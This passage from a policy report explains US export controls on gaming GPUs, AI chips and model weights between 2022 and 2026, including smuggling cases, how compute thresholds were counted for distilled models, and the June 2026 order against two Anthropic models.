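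A year later, BIS closed the gap by dropping the connection test, which brought the RTX 4090 under the controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) reported that Nvidia listed the card alongside its A100 and H100 data-center chips, and that the license requirement extended to any system containing one of them. A gaming computer with an RTX 4090 was therefore covered too. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Nvidia described requirements for China and dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

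The government still treated the gaming card as less urgent. On October 23, 2023, it told Nvidia that the controls on some chips applied immediately instead of in mid-November. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), these were products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that Nvidia designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia did not name the RTX 4090 among the affected products.

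BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing for gaming cards above the limit and for the weaker data-center chips. To use it for China, an exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days in advance and wait to hear whether it needed a license. Apple had faced a similar notice rule for its Power Mac G4 in 1999.

Nvidia made a slower card instead. The RTX 4090 D, which it launched in China in December 2023, has 14,592 active processing cores, against 16,384 in the original, at the same clock speed:

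**5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 = 4,707**

The version of the card that Nvidia could legally sell in China has 98% of the performance that export controls allow. Nvidia estimated that it was about 5% slower than the original in demanding games, and it kept all 24 gigabytes of memory. An AI developer in China who bought it lost about a tenth of the original's speed.

The limit stayed the same for the next generation, so Nvidia had to reduce performance by more. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 has a TPP of 6,704, and Nvidia cut AI performance by 29% for the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, to bring its TPP down to about 4,750. The Chinese card kept the same number of cores, so games ran almost as well. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with a version that had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792. The change apparently kept the card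 below a limit on memory speed that officials had introduced that April, when they blocked sales of the H20, a data-center chip for China.

Chinese buyers could also get the original RTX 4090. In November 2023 Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese workshops were removing the chips and memory from thousands of these cards and mounting them on new boards that fit into servers. The cards had entered the country lawfully before the rule took effect, or had come in afterwards through resellers. Although they were sold for gaming, they could be used in data centers.

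### The two rules of 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS wrote the rule with Nvidia's H200 in mind, a data-center chip with about three times the TPP of an RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 also fall below both thresholds.

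The conditions for the easier review suit large orders better than retail sales. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test each batch, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company sells for use in the United States. The easier review also covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for cards shipped to China from factories elsewhere in Asia, where companies make most graphics cards.

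By late November the Commerce Department had approved sales of about 880,000 such chips to Chinese buyers, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy.

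The November rule covers chips that stay outside China. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The new license requirement took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies when an exporter knows that a data center will provide Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

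The threshold corresponds to these quantities:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| H100 (data center) | 15,824 | 759 |

At their launch price, 2,271 RTX 4090s would cost about $3.6 million and draw about a megawatt at full power. The rule covers them, since it applies to everything in 3A090 except memory. The RTX 4090 is in that entry, even though it is a gaming card, because its TPP exceeds 4,800. As worded, the rule does not cover the RTX 5080, the RTX 4090 D or any slower gaming card. An operator could install 3,332 RTX 5080s, with the same total TPP, without needing a license for any of them under this provision.

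Building the card into another product does not exempt it from the rule. The rule also covers computers that contain these chips, under ECCN 4A090, and products in a set of entries ending in ".z". One of these entries, 5A992.z, covers products that contain a controlled chip but would otherwise qualify for the lighter treatment given to mass-market encryption. The de minimis exemption does not apply.

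BIS adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a data center and in any other data centers that share work with it, whereas its 2006 formula for computers ignored clusters of ordinary servers. The total overstates the usefulness of gaming cards, which exchange data slowly and have little memory. For example, 2,271 RTX 4090s have the same total TPP as 759 H100s but are much worse for training a large model.

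A shop that sells one card to a student cannot know that the card will end up in a data center, so the rule barely affects retail sales. But the rule still applies after the first sale, and an operator that later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

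The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. As written, this covers an RTX 4090 shipped to a shop in São Paulo, unless a license exception applies. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule replaced, would have required licenses worldwide. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (April 2025) objected that the AI Diffusion Rule affected "both data center and consumer products".

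### Smuggled chips

Most of the known smuggling cases involve data-center chips, which are worth far more per kilogram than gaming cards. An H100 is still a mass-produced item about the size of a hardback book, and distributors sell it in quantity. The main cases so far are:

- **Texas, 2025.** Smugglers removed Nvidia's labels from H100 and H200 chips and replaced them with those of an invented company. Prosecutors put the exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned one of the companies involved, pleaded guilty in October 2025.
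- **California, 2025.** Prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Press reports on the complaint mentioned RTX 4090 cards as well as H100s.
- **Super Micro, 2026.** In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of this California server maker and two other people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. They alleged that the group set up dummy servers to fool auditors.
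- **Aperia, Singapore.** Prosecutors accuse the chief executive of this cloud company, an early Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may be larger than any of these. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later announced that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but two of the eight data-center operators it had named to officials denied having the servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Singapore's authorities questioned a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and released her without charge. Two people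 who know her told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That figure may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Estimates of the total vary widely because most of the trade is hidden. In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In November 2026 Grunewald judged that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting chips was generally legal, so that share includes computing power the chip rules allowed as well as chips smuggled in violation of them.

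Physical limits sometimes expose a scheme. A Bangkok company in the Super Micro case reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, a large part of Thailand's total data-center capacity of a few hundred megawatts. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could explain and still received them.

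Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that there was evidence of chip diversion. On December 1, 2026, he told members of Congress that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a confession that Nvidia had smuggled chips, which goes well beyond the remarks it reports. The day before, Nvidia had announced that it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. The tool may work for operators that have a contract and a network connection with Nvidia, but a gaming card bought in a shop comes with neither.

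### Who checks

BIS has a small budget and staff for this work. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's purchases alone were worth about 24 times the 2024 budget. The bureau has had between 500 and 600 employees in recent years, and they license and police exports of everything on the control list, from machine tools to firearms. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted a single BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

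The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule with BIS, according to the announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies do much of the checking. Data centers, foundries and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, and under the January rule private laboratories test the chips. This costs the government little, but a company that would profit from a suspicious order makes the first decision about it.

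### Commercial chips in Russian weapons

Missiles and drones mostly use older, cheaper chips than AI does. Manufacturers sell these chips by the million for cars, appliances and factory equipment, which makes them the hardest to restrict with export controls.

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, published a study of 27 Russian weapons and military systems captured or recovered in Ukraine. It found at least 450 different foreign components, about 70% of them from American companies. At least 80 were already under US export controls, so Russia had evaded the rules to get them. Many of the rest were ordinary parts that Russia could buy easily. By 2025 a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence listed more than 4,000 foreign components.

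Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told senators in May 2022 that Ukrainians had found Russian equipment full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators. If that was common, chip controls would need to cover kitchen appliances too. But later investigations mostly traced the parts to distributors and trading companies, which are a more practical source of thousands of identical chips.

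After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies required licenses for nearly all chips bound for Russia. They also agreed on a list of 50 customs codes for the goods that Russian weapons makers need most, with integrated circuits at the top. The controls no longer depended on how advanced a chip was, because almost any working microcontroller could be useful in a drone.

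The goods then took longer routes. A typical chip might go from an American company's factory in Asia to an authorized distributor, then to a trading company in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, which would resell it to Russia. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, analyzed about $2 billion of shipments from Hong Kong to Russia in the last five months of 2023 and found that about 40% by value were on the allies' list. The Kyiv School of Economics and a working group at Stanford calculated in January 2024 that Russia's imports of these battlefield goods had fallen by only about 10% from before the sanctions.

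Courts have imprisoned some middlemen. Nikolay Goltsev, who lived in Canada, received 40 months for shipping electronics to Russia through companies in Brooklyn, and prosecutors found the same kinds of parts in Russian missiles and helicopters. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian who ran front companies in Hong Kong, received three years over small displays used in rifle scopes and night vision goggles. The chipmakers have mostly faced criticism. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee faulted Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices for weak oversight of their distributors, and in December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued the first three in Texas.

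### Whether a leaking control is worth having

Defenders of these controls argue that evasion takes money and time, not that the controls stop it entirely. The best evidence of the added expense concerns prices. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies compared Chinese exports of controlled goods to Russia with those to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by 87% for Russia and 9% for everyone else. Analysts usually measure Russia's imports in dollars, so some of the apparent recovery in those imports was only Russia paying more for fewer goods.

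The markup matters more when chips make up a larger share of the buyer's costs. Suppose a missile contains 100 foreign chips at $10 each. An 87% markup adds only $870 to a weapon that may cost more than $1 million. Delays, counterfeits and missing parts probably matter more, but they are harder to measure. In an AI data center, chips are the largest expense. If a company needs 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, a smuggler's premium of 30% adds $90 million, and the buyer gets no warranty or technical support.

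The number of chips needed also matters. One microcontroller can guide one missile, so Russia needs only modest numbers of parts and might get enough even if controls stopped nine in ten shipments. A company training AI models can use every chip it can get. If half its order fails to arrive, it has half the computing power it ordered, and it has to find, pay for and move each replacement separately.

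Huang argues the opposite, that bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and push them to improve, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Part of this is hard to dispute, since a company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy from a Chinese supplier. But Nvidia would gain from the sales, and Chinese buyers were still paying for smuggled and rented American chips in 2026, which suggests that domestic chips did not yet meet their needs. The controls gain time while that remains true, but they lose most of their value once a Chinese factory can supply a comparable chip in quantity.

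## The United States control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

Chip controls make it harder to train a powerful AI model, but anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them. In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091, which controlled the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. BIS never enforced the control and deleted it in November 2026. The text still matters for consumer devices because its drafters had to decide how to treat a controlled model that someone has shrunk to fit on smaller hardware.

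### What the entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied 4E091 to the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, chiefly its weights, and an operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, and 30,000 such chips would take just over three months.

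The entry's technical notes explain how to count. For each piece of training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then corrects itself, which takes about four more:

**Training operations = 6 × number of parameters × pieces of training data**

BIS illustrated this with a very simple network, but AI developers use the same shortcut for language models, where the pieces of data are tokens (words or parts of words). The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. By this shortcut, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data does not.

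Above the threshold, an exporter needed a license for every country. BIS would presume denial for any end user headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Poland, Portugal, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list, so companies headquartered there faced the same presumption as Chinese companies.

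BIS classed weights as technology, although the rule's preamble describes AI models as "software programs". This made the control much stricter, because technology gets neither the usual relief for software sold at retail nor a de minimis threshold when it is inside goods, so a foreign phone maker could not have argued that the model was a small part of the phone's price. The deemed-export rule applied too, so BIS had to exempt regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country. Otherwise an American laboratory might have needed licenses for some of its engineers.

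### The exclusions for open models

4E091 did not apply to:

- weights that their developer had published;
- models that somebody made by training a published model further, within a limit;
- closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

The preamble limits further training to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, but the entry itself, which has legal force, allows 2.5 × 10²⁵. In either version, the limit rises to 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model if that is higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add 5 × 10²⁵ and keep the result out of the entry. Very few companies could afford to exceed even the lower figure, which is more than half the operations Meta used to train all of Llama 3.1.

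The exclusion for weaker closed models was meant to let the 4E091 threshold rise whenever somebody published a better model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to match. This would not have required a new rule, unlike raising the notice level for computers that applied to Apple's Power Mac G4 in 1999. An exporter could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to do it.

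The exemption in the entry was narrower than the one described in the preamble. According to the preamble, BIS would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The entry, however, compared operations rather than abilities, and it assumed that the developer used the most efficient published methods. If an efficient team had published an excellent model that anyone could match with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a less efficient company that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse closed model would still have needed a license to export it, because its total was above both 2 × 10²⁵ and the entry's threshold of 10²⁶.

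### Why BIS wanted the control

BIS argued mainly that weights are the one part of an advanced model that a hostile group cannot easily get in another way. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and outsiders can work out much of the rest, but training comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make, for example, a biological weapon. A company can cut off a user of its hosted model, but not someone who runs a copy on their own computer.

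The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial because it reasoned that a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could have the model's full abilities permanently. Copying the weights requires only basic computer equipment, so after a single diversion, copies could spread around the world and nobody could recall them.

BIS chose the 10²⁶ threshold because models below it were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts also expected the next generation, at or above 10²⁶, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS did not present test results for a model above the threshold to support this forecast.

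The argument about irrecoverable copies applies even more strongly to open weights, which anyone can download as soon as they are published, but BIS did not control them. BIS justified this by saying that it knew of no published model above 10²⁶ operations, that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that openness benefited small companies and safety researchers, citing translation apps as an example. This was a reasonable judgment about the models of January 2025, but the resulting rule was odd. A company could post the weights of a model above the threshold online without a license, while an application to sell the same weights to one customer in Warsaw would have faced a presumption of denial.

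### A controlled model on a phone

Suppose an American company had wanted to put a controlled model on a phone and sell it worldwide. A phone has room for perhaps three billion weights, and 15 trillion tokens would be a generous amount of training for a model of that size:

**6 × 3 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²³ operations**

This is about 1/370 of the threshold. A model that small would need more than five quadrillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations on its own. Phone models trained from scratch were therefore never likely to fall under 4E091, and the control could apply to a consumer device only if it carried a shrunken version of a much larger model.

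Quantizing such a model did not remove it from control, because the entry was based only on the number of training operations, which quantization does not change. BIS stated this explicitly for foreign models in a note to a new foreign direct product rule. The rule brought a model under US jurisdiction if it was trained abroad on chips or servers that were subject to the EAR and listed in the advanced-chip entries. In practice, this meant most large models trained on Nvidia's data-center chips, in any country. Under the note, the rule still covered a model after fine-tuning, quantization or similar changes, even if the developer made them on an ordinary computer.

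Suppose a French company trained a 400-billion-weight model past the threshold on Nvidia chips near Paris. At 4 bits per weight, the file would take about 200 gigabytes, which is far too much for a phone but would fit on an expensive desktop computer. A shop in Brazil could not have sold such a computer with the model installed unless BIS had licensed it. The control would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

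The company would next have looked for a license exception. Only one covered 4E091, Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It allowed exports of weights to companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country, including their facilities elsewhere, other than in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The condition was that the weights sit in a facility meeting the security standards that BIS had written for data centers. Those standards included:

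- compliance with federal security controls for the most sensitive unclassified systems, certified every year by an outside assessor;
- no windows in the server area, and either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- storage of the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization uses;
- vetting of everyone with unescorted access, and a program to detect insider threats;
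- records of how people used the system.

A phone meets none of these requirements. For example, a facility had to limit how quickly information could leave through any interface connected to the weights, and an interface fast enough to leak them within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API (a channel through which other programs send requests). For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is roughly 127 kilobytes per second. Someone who gets into a phone's storage can copy a 1.5-gigabyte model over a USB cable in well under a minute.

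Under the exception, a Korean manufacturer such as Samsung could have received controlled weights in a secure data center in South Korea. The exception would no longer have applied once the company copied the weights onto phones for sale, because they would have left the secure facility.

The remaining option was an ordinary license. BIS intended to presume approval for partner countries, so an application for France might have succeeded, while one for Poland would probably have failed. Under the rule, an end user's status also depended on the location of its headquarters, which makes little sense for a person buying a phone. On a literal reading, a customer who bought the phone in Chicago and carried it to Warsaw would also have needed a license, because the exceptions travelers normally rely on did not cover 4E091.

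The buyer in Warsaw could still have used the same model over the internet, since BIS placed no new restrictions on apps and APIs. BIS wanted to share the models' capabilities while keeping their weights in a few guarded places. The control would have favored hosted models over on-device ones wherever a device maker needed the capabilities of a model above the threshold.

### Counting a distilled model

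Distillation was the harder problem because nothing in the file of the smaller model (the "student") connects it to the larger one (the "teacher"). BIS dealt with this by counting some of the teacher's operations toward the student's total.

Under the counting rule, the exporter first checks whether more than 10% of the student's training operations involved unpublished data that a single teacher model generated. If not, only the student's own training operations count. If so, the exporter adds the operations the teacher used to generate the data. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, the exporter adds all the operations that went into training the teacher.

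The three-billion-weight phone model takes 2.7 × 10²³ operations to train. If its teacher is a closed model with a trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, training the teacher takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the teacher needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to write 30% of the student's training data. The table shows how the total changes with the teacher and the data.

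| How the company trained the phone model | What counts | Total operations | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on the closed teacher's unpublished output | Student's training | 2.7 × 10²³ | No |
| 30% on the closed teacher's unpublished output | Student's training, data generation, teacher's training | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 30% on the same output, after the company published it | Student's training | 2.7 × 10²³ | No |
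| 30% on unpublished output, but the teacher is open-weight | Student's training, data generation | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 30% on unpublished output from a closed teacher with 400 billion weights and 6 × 10²⁵ operations | Student's training, data generation, teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | No |

The model in the second row fits on a phone and would have needed a license for every country, although its own training was 370 times below the threshold. This is the clearest case in which 4E091 could have applied to an ordinary consumer device. BIS also prevented companies from avoiding the requirement by spreading the work over several closed teachers that each supplied less than 10% of the data. If the teachers together supplied more than 10%, the company still had to add the training operations of the largest one.

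Companies could still avoid the control in other ways. A company could train a small model mostly on ordinary web text and use the teacher's answers only in the final fine-tuning, which usually takes a small fraction of the operations. The model would stay under 10% and still copy some of the teacher's most useful behavior. A company could also publish the generated data before training on it, which would have taken the student out of the entry completely. Few would do so readily, because the data would help competitors.

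The rule would have been hard to enforce even against a company that broke it outright. Officials can measure a chip's speed or a camera's frame rate from a sample, but they cannot tell from a file of weights how many operations were used in training or who wrote the training data. BIS would have had to rely on the developer's own records, and a foreign developer that distilled an American model through its public API would have had no reason to keep honest ones.

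### How the control ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. The compliance date for the storage standards was January 15, 2026. BIS also warned cloud companies about customers whose parent company was outside the partner countries. If such a customer trained a model above the threshold on a cloud company's servers, the company was to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad.

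On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's account of the rule that later replaced it describes protests from industry and American allies. Many of the objections concerned the original rule's limits on chips, and the control on model weights was dropped along with them.

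The announcement left the control on weights in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that shipped controlled weights without a license was still breaking the rule, although officials had promised not to enforce it. Officials could withdraw that promise, and the law firm Pillsbury describes companies as left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

Meanwhile, Commerce worked on a replacement. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the White House budget office received a final rule from BIS titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026. BIS had earlier said it planned to rescind "portions" of the 2025 rule, so some control on weights could have remained. Commerce withdrew the draft in March.

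In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May announcement was itself a rule. This matters because the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject it. Commerce argued that it had only started the repeal process and told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

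In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated May 12, GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not final and so not yet open to review. But it found that the order not to enforce was final, applied to everyone, and suspended real obligations, including the license requirement for weights. GAO distinguished this from cases in which an agency only changes its enforcement priorities. In 2023, for example, the Education Department delayed penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, but the borrowers still owed the money. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the duties themselves. GAO therefore concluded that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

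The decision affirmed Congress's right to review such announcements but changed nothing for exporters, because GAO cannot make an agency enforce its regulations. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 rule, including 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. It kept some chip provisions. Morrison Foerster reports that these include a license exception for companies that make or store advanced chips on the way to a customer.

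The control on weights was therefore law for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows from experience whether it would have kept weights from being diverted or how much it would have cost developers.

### Is training compute the right measure?

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's ability. It argued that researchers agree more training compute gives a better model if the design stays the same, and that developers fix a compute budget before they start. BIS also promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

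A compute threshold has practical advantages. A company knows its compute budget months before it knows what the model can do, so it can find out early whether it will need a license. Compute is also hard to misreport, because 10²⁶ operations require a large data center and produce invoices and electricity bills. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, the computing alone would cost around $140 million, so the threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they recommended compute as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely, not as the sole basis for restrictions.

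Evidence since then has mostly weakened the link between compute and ability across models with different designs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly tied with Llama on a broad exam of general knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%) and clearly beat it on competition-style mathematics (90.2% against 73.8%). Developers' own tests tend to favor their products, but with a tenfold advantage in compute, Llama should have scored well ahead.

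A small amount of the right kind of extra training can also improve a model substantially. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, by rewarding it for correct answers to difficult problems. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000, against roughly $5.6 million for V3. This training would add little to the count under a threshold set in total operations. R1 and similar models also think longer before answering, and that computing does not count as training.

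OpenAI's models are another example of how ranking models by training operations can put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is older and generally weaker. OpenAI had moved its effort from initial training to the later stages. Epoch AI expected total compute to grow again in later models, so the estimate does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

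A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when BIS published the rule would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ when BIS deleted it. The speed limits on computers failed because ordinary products became faster than the limits allowed, whereas a compute threshold fails because models can gain dangerous abilities with less compute than it specifies. Smaller models also need less memory, so the abilities that fall below the threshold are the ones getting closer to running on consumer hardware.

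Testing a model's capabilities would address the risk more directly, but test results alone are a poor basis for a license requirement. They arrive after training and depend on how hard the testers try, and a company that wants to avoid a license has a reason to aim for a low score. 4E091 relied on benchmarks to decide which open model was the most advanced, so BIS would have faced these problems anyway.

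The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold more cautiously. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. That approach suits a number that correlates only loosely with danger, but regulators need time to study individual models, and an exporter with a shipment of phones waiting at a port needs an answer sooner.

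## The June 2026 order against two hosted models

The 2025 control on model weights would have let foreigners keep using American AI models over the internet. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. It was the first time the United States had used export controls against an AI model already on sale. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and the department lifted the order 18 days later.

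### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick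 threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons.

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans under these terms. But it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off all users from both models. Its weaker models stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable until July 1, the day after the department lifted the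 controls on both models.

### An "is informed" letter

BIS normally creates a license requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also send an "is informed" letter privately telling one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and has often followed them with public rules. The June letter was new in its breadth, as it named no customer and no country.

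One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The law also sets out an interagency and public-notice process for identifying such technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

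The other ground was an EAR provision on "military-intelligence" users, which lets BIS require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreigner in every country. The requirement covers people with no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable in Ottawa.

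Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, which did not cover online use.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When someone in Toronto asks a hosted model a question, the text goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer. An export control can apply only if something controlled has left the country or passed to a foreigner. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered whether that could be the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

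The weights fit export law best, but they stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

Access is what Lutnick's letter restricted, and BIS had spent years telling companies that access was not an export. It issued three advisory opinions on the question:

- In BIS (2009), the bureau advised that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
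- In 2011 it advised that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' data. The technician's access to other controlled software or technology could still need a license, as Learn Export Compliance notes.
- In BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the question concerned encryption programs that many foreign governments could not receive without a license. BIS answered that those governments could use the programs on an American server, since "there is no export of software".

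The 2014 opinion sharply distinguished using a program from having a copy of it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that the foreign customer would use the software exactly as if it were on their own hard drive.

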